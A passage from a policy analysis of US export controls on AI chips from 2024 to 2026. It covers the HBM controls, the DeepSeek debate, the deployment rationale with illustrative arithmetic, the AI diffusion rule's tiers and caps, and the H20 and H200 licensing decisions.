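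In the preamble to *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS justified its HBM controls by saying that HBM provides the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models and supercomputing applications need. It said these applications can serve military and intelligence purposes, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. In the accompanying press release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), BIS called HBM "critical to both AI training and inference at scale". BIS had not tied any of its chip limits to inference in 2023, so this was an addition to the official case.

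It was a small one, however. BIS said the December package had two main objectives, to slow China's "development of advanced AI" that could change warfare and to impair China's own semiconductor industry. Restricting how much AI China could run was not among them. Several of the uses BIS feared, such as sifting large volumes of information for commanders, do depend on running models, but so did several it had named in 2022.

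Heim told ChinaTalk that the memory control would probably affect deployment more than training, but he didn't think the documents explicitly gave this as a reason for it. His technical point is sound for long texts and many simultaneous users. But Huawei needs HBM for any competitive AI chip, including one for training. BIS also still allowed Nvidia to sell finished H20s, which contain HBM, and that would be odd if officials had mainly wanted to limit Chinese inference.

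### DeepSeek and the claim that the controls had failed

DeepSeek released V3, a conventional pre-trained model, in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which it made by adding reinforcement learning to V3. R1 performed about as well as o1. DeepSeek published the weights of both models and reported that V3's final training run had used roughly 2,000 H800s and cost about $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 18%, a loss of $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

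Several think tanks quickly drew conclusions about the controls from R1. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* said the model had arrived "contrary to what export controls promised". Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further, suggesting that the controls may have sped up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. In Britain, RUSI's *DeepSeek’s Disruption* made the more modest claim that cutting-edge AI no longer depends exclusively on massive computing resources and advanced chips.

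Whether the controls had failed depends on their goal. BIS had never promised that they would stop a Chinese company from training a strong model on 2,000 chips. But Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead, and by that standard a Chinese model less than a year behind the American ones was a poor result.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which worked about as well as H100s for its purposes. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 limits were badly drawn, but weak evidence about the revised 2023 limits, which covered the H800.

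The suggestion that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient is harder to test, since nobody knows what its engineers would have done with unlimited chips. But they had more than 2,000 chips. Heim and Huang write in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that DeepSeek ran the first cluster of 10,000 A100s in Asia, and they cite reports that it had 50,000 H800s. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, gives the same total but describes it as a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Heim and Huang suspect that DeepSeek found its efficient methods by running many experiments, which takes a lot of chips. If they are right, a real shortage would have slowed this work.

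### Replies from Heim, Amodei and Ord

Heim and Huang defend the controls with arguments about both training and deployment. They argue that the effect on training would come later. In January 2025, Chinese companies were still using data centres that they had filled with tens of thousands of chips before the restrictions, while American companies were building centres for hundreds of thousands. If the next generation of models took 100,000 chips to train, the gap would begin to matter. They also distinguish two results of better algorithms. The "access effect" lets a small company afford a capability that used to be expensive, and the "performance effect" lets a company with a large cluster use the same methods to build a stronger model. DeepSeek's efficiency therefore did not necessarily close the gap with American companies.

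On deployment, they argue that the controls can hold back a whole industry more easily than they can stop one training run. They say AI companies used 60–80% of their computing power for deployment even before reasoning models. They give no source for the figure, but Ord's arithmetic makes it plausible. A company short of chips would serve fewer users, grow more slowly and produce less synthetic data for its next model.

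Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They say that DeepSeek's leaders admitted to a fourfold disadvantage in computing power, and quote its founder, Liang Wenfeng. But Liang is describing inefficiency in that quotation, not comparing numbers of chips. He says that his company needs twice the computing power for the same result, and twice that again because it uses data less efficiently. His remark that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips" supports their case much better.

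Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, relies mainly on training. He first denies that V3 was a sharp break in costs. He guesses that the cost of training a model of given quality falls by a factor of about four each year, and places V3 behind American models from a year earlier by a factor of two. On that basis V3 should have cost about eight times less than they did:

$6 million × 4 × 2 = $48 million

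Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on its own model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so V3 was roughly on trend. But this result depends heavily on Amodei's guess at the yearly rate of progress. With the rate of 1.68 a year that his team estimated in 2020, the expected cost of the earlier models would be only $20 million, so V3 may have beaten the trend. Amodei says that progress has sped up since then and that the older rate leaves out improvements in hardware.

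Amodei wrote that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips to make and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get those chips, both countries would have such systems, but if it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have them for a time. They might then use AI to build still better AI, which could make their lead last. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would find it hard to hide ten or a hundred billion dollars' worth. As the head of a competitor, he had a commercial interest in the outcome, and he insisted that the controls were not a way to avoid competition.

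Amodei's essay mentions deployment mostly in passing. He calls the coming systems "countries of geniuses in a datacenter", which implies many copies working at once, and he wants to ban the H20 although it is weak for training. A footnote says the aim is to prevent military dominance and that China should still benefit from AI in science and medicine. Limiting training fits that aim fairly well, provided Chinese hospitals can use models from elsewhere, but limiting how much AI China can run fits it badly because hospitals and armies would compete for the same chips.

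Ord's essay, published on 13 February 2025, is about how AI governance changes if companies use more computation to run models. It does not discuss export controls, though it is sometimes useful to their defenders. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, a company can run only 1% as many tasks on the same chips, so a new model can do less on its first day. Stolen weights also lose value, because the thief still has to pay for inference. So do published weights such as R1's, although the version of the essay issued by the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says only that their importance would "somewhat" fall.

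Other parts of Ord's analysis complicate the case for the controls. Companies can divide inference among many small data centres, which are harder for governments to track than one huge site. Ord also considers whether companies will use most of the extra inference for training. A developer would let a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar way and beat an earlier champion program 100 games to none. If this works for language models, chips bought for inference will also help produce better models, so limiting deployment would also limit training.

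### The deployment argument, step by step

Put together, these authors' points support an argument that none of them sets out in full:

1. A finished model is hard to withhold. A rival can download it, steal it, or train an equivalent a year later for less money.
2. Every running copy of the model occupies chips, which somebody has to manufacture, ship and supply with electricity.
3. If two countries have equally good models, the one with more chips can therefore run more copies.
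4. The economic and military value of AI grows with the number of copies at work.
5. Export controls reduce the number of chips China can use, so they remain worthwhile even if its models are as good as America's.

The first two steps rest on a contrast between trained models, which people can easily share, and chips, which are tangible goods. Sastry and Heim (2024) had already drawn this contrast in a paper on governing AI through computing power. Heim told ChinaTalk that the product of tens of thousands of chips is a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. *Scaling inference*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, extends the reasoning to theft, arguing that even if a foreign state steals a frontier model, the country with the most chips and power for inference may still outcompete that state.

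People who thought the controls existed to stop China from training good models saw DeepSeek's R1 as an objection to the controls, but for someone who accepts the five steps, R1 only confirms the first. Heim had made the main points in the ChinaTalk interview before R1 appeared, so the argument's defenders did not simply invent it afterwards as an excuse. However, he was already answering questions about DeepSeek's earlier models.

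Heim also thought that the effects of a chip shortage would compound. A company that can serve one million users instead of ten million collects less data and earns less revenue, so it has less money to buy chips for training its next model. He accepted that Chinese state subsidies could break this cycle.

In the same interview, Miller identified the fourth step. A regulator worried about training can name the dangerous application it wants to prevent. Miller suggested that if the concern is infrastructure that could run a million different applications, the argument becomes more about productivity and less about particular threats to national security. Heim replied that it depended and described how the reasoning behind the controls had evolved, but he did not dispute Miller's point. The point matters for law as well as policy, because BIS has to justify its rules on national security or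 foreign policy grounds.

### An AI workforce in numbers

The size of the AI workforce follows from three quantities:

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Suppose that one country has 500,000 chips, that each produces 1,000 tokens a second in total, and that each agent needs 50 tokens a second. These are round figures for illustration, not estimates of any real stock. Each chip then serves 20 agents at once, and the country can run 10 million:

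500,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 10,000,000

A country with a tenth of the chips can run 1 million agents. The gap in agents matches the gap in chips only because the example assumes the two countries are otherwise alike. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Agents on 500,000 chips | Agents on 50,000 chips | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries alike | 10 million | 1 million | 10 |
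| Each country sets aside 30,000 chips for training | 9.4 million | 400,000 | 23.5 |
| The smaller country gets four times as many tokens from each chip | 10 million | 4 million | 2.5 |
| The smaller country's chips are a quarter as fast | 10 million | 250,000 | 40 |
| The smaller country has a weaker model and compensates with longer reasoning | 10 million | about 37,000 | about 270 |
| The smaller country adds 200,000 domestic chips, each a third as fast | 10 million | 2.3 million | 4.3 |

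Setting chips aside for training more than doubles the gap, because training a frontier model takes the same number of chips in either country and uses most of the smaller stock. A shortage hurts deployment most in a country that also trains its own models. If it downloads someone else's models instead, it can use all 50,000 chips to run them.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

Assuming equal efficiency is reasonable only if good ideas spread. DeepSeek made V3 cheaper to run, and a fourfold gain that it kept to itself would shrink the gap in the example from 10 to 2.5. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, and Amodei expected American companies to adopt them soon, which would make both workforces four times larger and return the ratio to 10. Ideas also travel the other way, and Heim complained that staff of American companies give away valuable techniques at parties in San Francisco. Hardware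 is harder to copy, and Heim estimated that chips from the most advanced factories have four to six times the performance of chips from factories without the best equipment. That would make China's position worse than a count of chips suggests.

The deployment argument's assumption that both countries have equally good models matters even more. Ord offers a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training (more exactly, 10 to the power of 0.7). By that rule, a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 27 times as much inference to match the other, so the smaller country could run only about 37,000 agents instead of a million. Ord warns against relying on such formulas, since longer reasoning helps a great deal with mathematics and programming and much less with other tasks. Even so, a model with less training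 clearly needs more inference to compensate. When the models are unequal, the quality of each copy can matter more than the number of copies, which strengthens the older argument about training.

The assumption about demand was the most doubtful at the time. A shortage of chips limits deployment only if customers want more AI than the chips can supply. Miller told ChinaTalk that renting an AI chip reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage. He also noted that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had not increased their investment as steadily as Google or Microsoft. He suggested the Chinese companies doubted the market, remembered the government's crackdown on technology companies, or feared a chatbot would say something embarrassing about Xi Jinping.

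This evidence predates R1. Large H20 orders in early 2025 indicate that demand rose sharply after R1's release, although some buyers may have been stocking up in case of a ban. The larger country faces the same question. If companies give their first million agents the most valuable work, the tenth million will add less, and a tenfold lead in agents will bring less than a tenfold lead in output.

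Chinese substitutes could slowly undo the argument, but in early 2025 they looked weak. Amodei quoted an article he had written with Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, which called Huawei's Ascend chips substantially less capable than Nvidia's and noted that no significant cluster of them existed outside China. Analysts at TechInsights had taken apart an Ascend 910B and concluded that TSMC had probably made its processor, in breach of American rules. Heim thought this might indicate production trouble at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Still, the last row of the table shows how much a large number of mediocre chips could achieve, and BIS evidently took the possibility seriously, since one of its two objectives in December 2024 was to impair the Chinese chip industry.

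The number of chips inside China also doesn't measure what Chinese companies can use. Heim and Huang observed that DeepSeek could still rent computing power from foreign cloud providers without limit.

Finally, some dangerous uses of AI need few copies of a model. Heim and Huang write in a note that limits on computing power could be a serious obstacle to mass surveillance but matter less for an application with a single user. Ord expects that somebody might first use enormous amounts of inference on a few important tasks. A small part of the 50,000 chips could be enough to produce one excellent answer for a military planner or to carry out a cyberattack on one target. It could also be enough to help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, one of the fears BIS cited in support of the memory control. The deployment argument is therefore strongest for surveillance, large-scale military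 analysis and the economy as a whole, and weak for threats that a single capable model could pose.

### Who first spoke of an AI workforce?

Heim compared AI agents to employees in the ChinaTalk interview of about December 2024. With ten times the computing power of a competitor, he said, "I essentially have 10x more AI agents — or 'employees' — working for me." He was talking about agents that help with AI research, and presented their number as one of several effects of a chip shortage. This is an early, clear use of the idea in the export control debate, but probably not its origin. Ord reports that Amodei had already estimated in 2024 that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies of it.

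The comparison is rough, because an agent that runs day and night works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee but may fail at tasks the employee would find easy.

Up to February 2025, the workforce version of the deployment rationale came from outside analysts. BIS did not use it in December 2024. In the memory rule and its press release, officials came closest with the phrase "inference at scale", and they gave no number of agents, copies or users that they wanted to keep China below. It is unclear whether any official described the stake as an AI workforce in a speech or hearing during 2025.

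## What was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 meant to protect?

On 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip controls from China and some forty other countries to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, required exporters to have a licence or a formal exception to send an advanced AI chip anywhere. BIS also controlled the weights of AI models for the first time. Officials said they wanted the most advanced training to stay in the United States and allied countries, while the rest of the world used American AI. But they pursued this partly by limiting how many chips most countries could own, which restricts running models as well as training them, so analysts disagreed about what the rule was for.

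### Three groups of countries

BIS divided the world into three groups, which commentators call tiers. The first consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy unlimited chips without a licence if they accepted certain conditions. The last group consisted of China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo, for which BIS kept its existing restrictions. The middle group contained all other countries, including Switzerland and Yemen.

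BIS chose the first group by asking whether a government had acted to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and whether local firms were likely to use AI in ways that served common security interests. BIS left out Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal, all NATO members. CSIS infers in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that Washington wanted partners whose export enforcement resembled its own, so even a dependable ally could be excluded.

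The worldwide licence requirement was mainly meant to keep chips from being diverted to China. BIS again cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Requiring licences everywhere would let BIS examine suspicious sales and know where the chips were.

Buyers in the middle group had four ways to get chips:

- A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, as long as the exporter notified BIS.
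- For larger orders the exporter needed a licence, which BIS would normally grant until the country reached 790 million TPP. That allowance had to last through 2027, but a government that gave Washington security assurances could have it doubled.
- A company that met strict security standards could become a "national validated end user", with its own allowance in each country where it built data centres.
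- A cloud company based in the first group could become a "universal validated end user" and build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group, within limits on how it distributed its chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips sent to validated companies do not count towards the limit of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, that is often described as a cap on each country. Several such companies could operate in the same country, so it could hold far more than 50,000.

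### How large were the caps?

The table converts the limits into H100s and shows how long that many chips would need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which BIS began to control a model's weights. It assumes that all the chips work on one run at 40% of their 16-bit speed.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | Days for 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One buyer's small orders in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | about 1,720 |
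| One country's licensed orders, through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 59 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 73 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 | 29 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 | 11 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 9 |

A buyer using only the chips from one year's small orders would need almost five years for such a run. BIS presented this exception as safe because the quantities were "well below" what it takes to train the most advanced models. But at the earlier illustrative figure of 20 agents per chip, the same 1,700 chips could run 34,000 AI agents at once, so someone mainly worried about foreign deployment would have found the exception generous.

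BIS based the allowances for validated companies on the clusters developers use for training. It estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need over the next three years, and set the allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind that estimate. The limits therefore preserved a lead over the middle group of countries without permanently capping their capability.

CSIS says the rule aims to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier and defines the frontier as 10²⁶ operations. This conflates two thresholds. BIS used 10²⁶ to decide which model weights to control, and as the table shows, 50,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in two months. Several owners would probably share a country's 50,000 chips, but a single validated company could own 100,000 by the end of 2025.

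The caps also limited deployment, since BIS counted a chip the same way whether it trained a model or answered customers' questions. But they covered only chips in the upper control tier, which did not include the H20. Countries in the middle group could buy as many H20s as they wanted, and Nvidia could still sell them to China. The H20 was so well suited to inference that BIS would have had good reason to include it if it had set out to limit foreign inference.

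One detail in the rule points the other way. BIS revised the procedure for less powerful chips that need only a notification before export to China. Exporters now had to state each chip's memory bandwidth, which often limits inference, and reviewers would check whether it exceeded 1,000 gigabytes a second. Reviewers would also ask whether the chips were going into a cluster and whether outside customers would use the cluster through the cloud. BIS had set no limit on memory bandwidth in 2023. It said only that the new questions would help it process notifications faster, so they don't establish why officials had begun to look at memory bandwidth.

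### Limits on cloud companies

Before the rule, the largest American cloud companies needed a licence for each shipment of advanced chips to their data centres in places such as the United Arab Emirates. The rule let them get a single authorisation, as universal validated end users, to build almost anywhere. In exchange, each company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place no more than 25% outside the first group of countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

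An American cloud company that owns chips equal to 2 million H100s would have to keep at least 1 million in the United States. It could place up to 500,000 in the middle group of countries, but no more than 140,000 in any one of them, so it would have to build in at least four to use its full allowance.

These limits mainly concern foreign training. If American companies built most of their new data centres in countries with cheap power and government subsidies, the largest training clusters might end up there. The White House said in its fact sheet on the rule that the arrangement would let trusted companies expand "while keeping frontier training at home". It also expected the 7% share to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips, which is ample capacity for serving foreign customers.

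BIS distinguished training from use more sharply in its rules on renting out chips. A buyer in the first group had to certify that it would not, without BIS's permission, rent companies from outside the group enough computing power to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. BIS did not require a similar promise about renting out chips to run models. The White House omitted this condition when it said that "no restrictions" applied to sales to the 18 partners.

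Officials and analysts disagreed about how much the rule restricted rented chips. According to Fortune (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said it would make it hard for competitors to use "smuggling and remote access" to evade the controls. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded after the release, Lennart Heim said a Chinese company could still use chips in a Malaysian data centre remotely, and that the rule did not cover this. Heim's statement is a little too broad, because of the condition on training and because BIS also told American cloud providers to be suspicious when foreign customers wanted to train very large models. But he was right about ordinary rental, since the rule put no comparable obstacle in the way of a Chinese company that wanted to rent chips to serve its users.

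### The control on model weights

BIS required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Exporters could expect a refusal for destinations outside the first group. However, an exception allowed companies based in the first group to store weights in the middle group if they protected the weights against theft. The control also covered models trained abroad on American chips or chips made with American technology.

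This part of the rule guards mainly against the theft of model weights. A thief can copy the weights quickly and pass them on. A developer that offers its model through a chatbot can block dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. BIS gave the example of a terrorist group that would need to obtain the weights only once to have the model's full abilities permanently.

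In controlling model weights, BIS was worried about how people might use a finished model, not about how many copies they could run. The deployment rationale gives little reason for this control, because a country with few chips will run few copies even if it steals the weights.

BIS exempted published model weights from the control. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since nobody would gain much by stealing it. CSIS points out that a developer in the middle group could train a large model on American chips and escape the control by publishing the weights. That might encourage open models, an area in which Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were already strong.

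### What the government said about training and use

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains why it chose to control chips and weights. BIS reasoned that a model is useless until training has set its weights. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, and developers planned much larger clusters by the end of the decade. BIS therefore concluded that it had to restrict exports of chips in quantities "sufficient to train" such models. It mentions inference only once, when discussing the memory controls of December 2024.

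BIS said its earlier rules restricted all advanced chip exports to China because Chinese military and intelligence services could use even small quantities. For most other countries, BIS was concerned only about large quantities. Training was thus the main reason for extending the controls to the rest of the world, while the agency still defended the restrictions on China largely in terms of military use.

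In the preamble to the diffusion rule, BIS said the 2022 controls were meant to stop foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced weapons modelling and "advanced AI capabilities". In 2022 it had written mostly about weapons, military decisions and surveillance, with AI as one of the means. BIS had also said then that it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI, so the new summary isn't wrong, but it gives AI development more emphasis.

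BIS saw foreign use of American AI largely as a benefit. It cited personal tutors, better climate models and more productive drug companies, and argued that people abroad might find applications that American firms would miss. It imposed no new restrictions on using models through apps or programming interfaces, which let a customer's software send requests to a model in the developer's data centre. BIS also said American companies might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. A middle-group country that reached its cap could therefore still use American models, as long as the weights stayed under the control of trusted companies.

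The White House presented the rule as protecting economic strength as well as security. It wanted to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails", meaning that other countries should depend on American chips, data centres and security standards. This resembles the market-share rationale, which officials usually use to argue for selling chips, but here it accompanied a limit on sales. President Biden also connected the rule with an older fear of offshoring. The Lexington Institute's *Biden’s Parting Shot on AI* quotes him as saying that the country must not offshore AI "as we once did with computer chips".

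In the same fact sheet, the White House promised to stop countries of concern from training advanced AI systems on chips sold abroad, but to keep allowing access for "general-purpose applications" such as telecommunications and banking. The wording is loose and may refer partly to buyers in other countries, but the most natural reading is that officials were willing to let Chinese banks and telephone companies run AI on chips outside China. That is hard to reconcile with a general wish to limit how much AI China can deploy. The White House did object to some uses, and said that countries of concern were already using AI for weapons development, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

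The officials who presented the rule also emphasised training. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the focus was "on the frontier", meaning the most capable models and the biggest clusters of chips, according to Good Morning America (2025). Sullivan was more specific than in 2022, when he had wanted the largest possible lead in computing without saying what the computers were for. In the BIS press release, he said the rule ensured that "frontier AI training infrastructure" would remain in the United States and closely allied countries, while also spreading American AI around the world.

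Raimondo expected enormous demand for running models. *Biden administration unveils new rules for AI chip, model exports* (2025) quotes her as saying that AI would become "ubiquitous in every business application in every industry around the world". She presented this as a source of economic and health benefits, but warned that the national security risks would grow as AI became more powerful. She did not say that the United States should limit the number of AI systems other countries could run.

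A senior official told reporters that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of China's and that "every minute counts" (Axios, 2025). The official said China would stockpile American hardware and try to set up computing facilities in third countries if the next administration froze the controls. The official measured the lead by the quality of models, which fits the training rationale. The fear about facilities abroad fits either rationale, because a Chinese company could use them for training or inference.

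### Did analysts agree that the rule was about training?

*Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, came closest to the official account. It infers three aims: to concentrate the training of large frontier models in the United States and trusted partners, to make other countries depend on American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative, and to deny China advanced chips and closed models. As evidence for the first, it cites the caps and the requirement that American cloud companies keep half of their computing power in the United States. Those limits also cover chips used for inference, but the way BIS calculated the validated companies' allowances makes training the more likely motive.

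Law firms mostly read the rule as aimed at training. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework Limiting the Diffusion* (2025) repeats BIS's concern about chips sufficient to train advanced models. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* describes a "chokepoint" strategy directed at what developers need for training, but adds that the data centres in question run both training and inference, and that the quotas would ration computing power in most countries.

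CSIS gives deployment more weight. Writing after DeepSeek's success, it argued that the American calculation still held because China faced "stubborn compute bottlenecks in inference scaling and deployment". This is CSIS's own analysis, and it does not quote an official who gave that reason. It also thinks the caps would leave fewer surplus chips for smugglers to take to China. That would hinder Chinese inference as much as training.

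Malaysia is the best example of how the caps might have limited Chinese deployment. CSIS cites projections by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that the country's data centres would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts there. BIS already prevented ByteDance from importing controlled chips even to Malaysia, but the company could rent chips that belonged to others. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 628 megawatts would supply nearly 450,000 of them:

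628,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 450,000

The real number was surely lower, since ByteDance would not fill all that space with AI chips. But the estimate helps explain why Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis called Malaysia's growth a red flag in the ChinaTalk discussion. A cap of 50,000 H100s on ordinary buyers would have left Malaysian companies with fewer chips to rent to Chinese ones. BIS did not ask whether these tenants wanted to train models or run them, so the caps could have limited Chinese deployment considerably without officials ever giving that as their purpose.

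Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, supported the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to BIS on 29 April, says the rule could help the United States extend its lead in both the "development and deployment of powerful AI". Anthropic urged the new administration to keep and strengthen the rule, partly because any delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries.

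Most of Anthropic's evidence concerns training. It cites an estimate that countries limited to older chips could face training costs ten times higher by 2027, because the controls would hold them at a fixed level while American chips improved. It also cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training computation fivefold each year and Chinese developers threefold. Over three years at those rates, the gap widens by a factor of more than four:

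5³ ÷ 3³ = 125 ÷ 27 ≈ 4.6

Epoch considered some of its estimates of Chinese models speculative, as Anthropic acknowledges in a note. These figures may show that the earlier controls slowed Chinese training, but they are not evidence of how much AI China could deploy.

Anthropic also argued that AI data centres might leave the United States as other industries had. The American share of world chip production fell from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and Chinese firms came to dominate solar panels and batteries, which American companies had first developed. This concern applies to all data centres, since a country that trained all the best models but ran most of them abroad would still depend on foreign power supplies and governments. This argument is closer to the White House's fear of offshoring than to the training or deployment rationale.

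### Objections from companies and governments

Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Axios reported that Nvidia, Oracle and industry groups expected it to damage American competitiveness and hold back innovation. The Semiconductor Industry Association's president said he was "deeply disappointed" in *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025). These companies stood to lose sales, but their objection could still be right. If buyers in the middle group turned to other suppliers, the United States would lose some of the influence that the White House hoped to gain from American rails.

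Cloud companies were divided. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS thought this would probably exceed the 7% limit. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company could "comply fully" with the security standards and still meet its customers' needs. A percentage limit is easier for a very large company to meet because 7% of its chips is a larger number, and such a company already has the staff to handle the security requirements. Heim told ChinaTalk that the rule might even reduce the number of licences companies like Microsoft needed.

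Defenders could also point out that the limits matched fairly well where data centres already were. According to SemiAnalysis data that CSIS cites, over half of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in the United States, and more than three quarters was in the first group as a whole. The percentages would therefore restrict most companies' future growth more than their present business. That did little to reassure countries such as Malaysia, India and Saudi Arabia, whose plans depended on growth.

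CSIS objected that the caps would soon allow fewer chips, calculating that 50,000 H100s have the computing power of only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,000 GB300s. A capped country would still get the same total computing power, but it would fall further behind the leaders, whose clusters keep growing while its allowance stays fixed until 2028. BIS had planned an eightfold increase for validated companies over the same period.

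Foreign governments objected to how the rule ranked them. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily described a fiery response from Beijing and "concern" in the European Union. The rule divided the EU's single market, because companies could send chips freely to Germany but not to Poland. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel bitterly slighted. It was more worried that countries in the middle group would build their own AI systems together, perhaps with Chinese open models, to reduce their dependence on Washington.

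Supporters of the rule answered that few of these countries had been serious competitors at the frontier anyway. CSIS replied that forbidding a country to try is quite different from telling it that it was never going to win. BIS allowed these countries to use AI and to train models behind the frontier, but their governments resented the lag itself. BIS could not remove that lag without giving up the rule's main aim.

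Industry groups also complained that BIS had acted hastily and without enough information. Raimondo replied that her agency had "taken pains" to consult companies and lawmakers, and Sullivan said officials had worked on the rule for eight months with advice from the private sector, as Export Compliance Daily reported. Raimondo conceded that "no rule is perfect" and hoped the next administration would use the comment period to listen to critics. BIS's interim final rule took effect at once, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. BIS counted shipments made before that date against the caps, which reduced the incentive to stockpile.

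### The decision not to enforce it

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It told its enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised to formally repeal and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

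These reasons closely follow the complaints of chip companies and foreign governments. BIS objected to the burden on American companies and to the ranking of friendly countries. It did not say that its predecessors had been wrong to worry about frontier training, or that they should have worried about inference instead. The Trump administration also wanted to sell American AI technology to trusted partners. The White House fact sheet of January had stated the same aim, but the administration rejected the caps that came with it.

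The older restrictions on China remained in force, and on the same day BIS issued guidance on the use of chips for training. According to the National Law Review, exporters might need a licence if they knew, or had reason to know, that somebody would use the chips to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in China and certain other countries. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes the guidance as an update of earlier advisory opinions. BIS no longer tried to keep most of the world a generation behind, but it still focused on training and again linked it to military users.

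## How were the H20 and H200 decisions of 2025 and 2026 justified?

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Three months later it agreed to grant such licences, and in December it allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to China. Officials defended both later decisions largely by arguing that China should keep using American technology. The H20 helps distinguish between the competing rationales for controls because it is slow at training but fast at generating text for small numbers of users. Restricting it therefore makes more sense as a way to limit how much AI China runs than as a way to limit training.

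### The case for banning the H20

An order from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, alarmed the Institute for Progress in the spring of 2025. By the Institute's count, it would have more than doubled the number of H20s in China. Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024 and that most of them probably went to China.

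The Institute wanted controls on inference chips, but its main concern was still the development of frontier models, with serving more users second. It argued that inference had become part of developing those models only after BIS wrote its controls. The Institute was therefore applying the training rationale to a chip that the existing thresholds had missed.

Somala's essay gives deployment more weight. He describes two contests, "innovation" (developing better models) and "diffusion" (putting them to use), and argues that inference helps with both. His most ambitious claim is that more inference chips would let a developer run more AI systems that do AI research at once. Their discoveries would improve the next systems, so a small early advantage might become decisive. But he notes that such systems need training chips for the experiments they propose. If experiments are the bottleneck,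 extra H20s will help less than he suggests.

Somala also estimates how far efficient software could make up for a shortage of chips. If China has a fifteenth of the hardware but runs its models 30 times as efficiently, it can run twice as much inference as the United States:

30 ÷ 15 = 2

The figure of 30 seems to be rounded up from his claim that o1 costs about 27 times as much to run as R1. That is also the ratio of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's list prices at the time, $60 and $2.19 per million output tokens. The real advantage was probably much smaller, because OpenAI's price presumably included a profit margin and American companies could copy DeepSeek's published methods.

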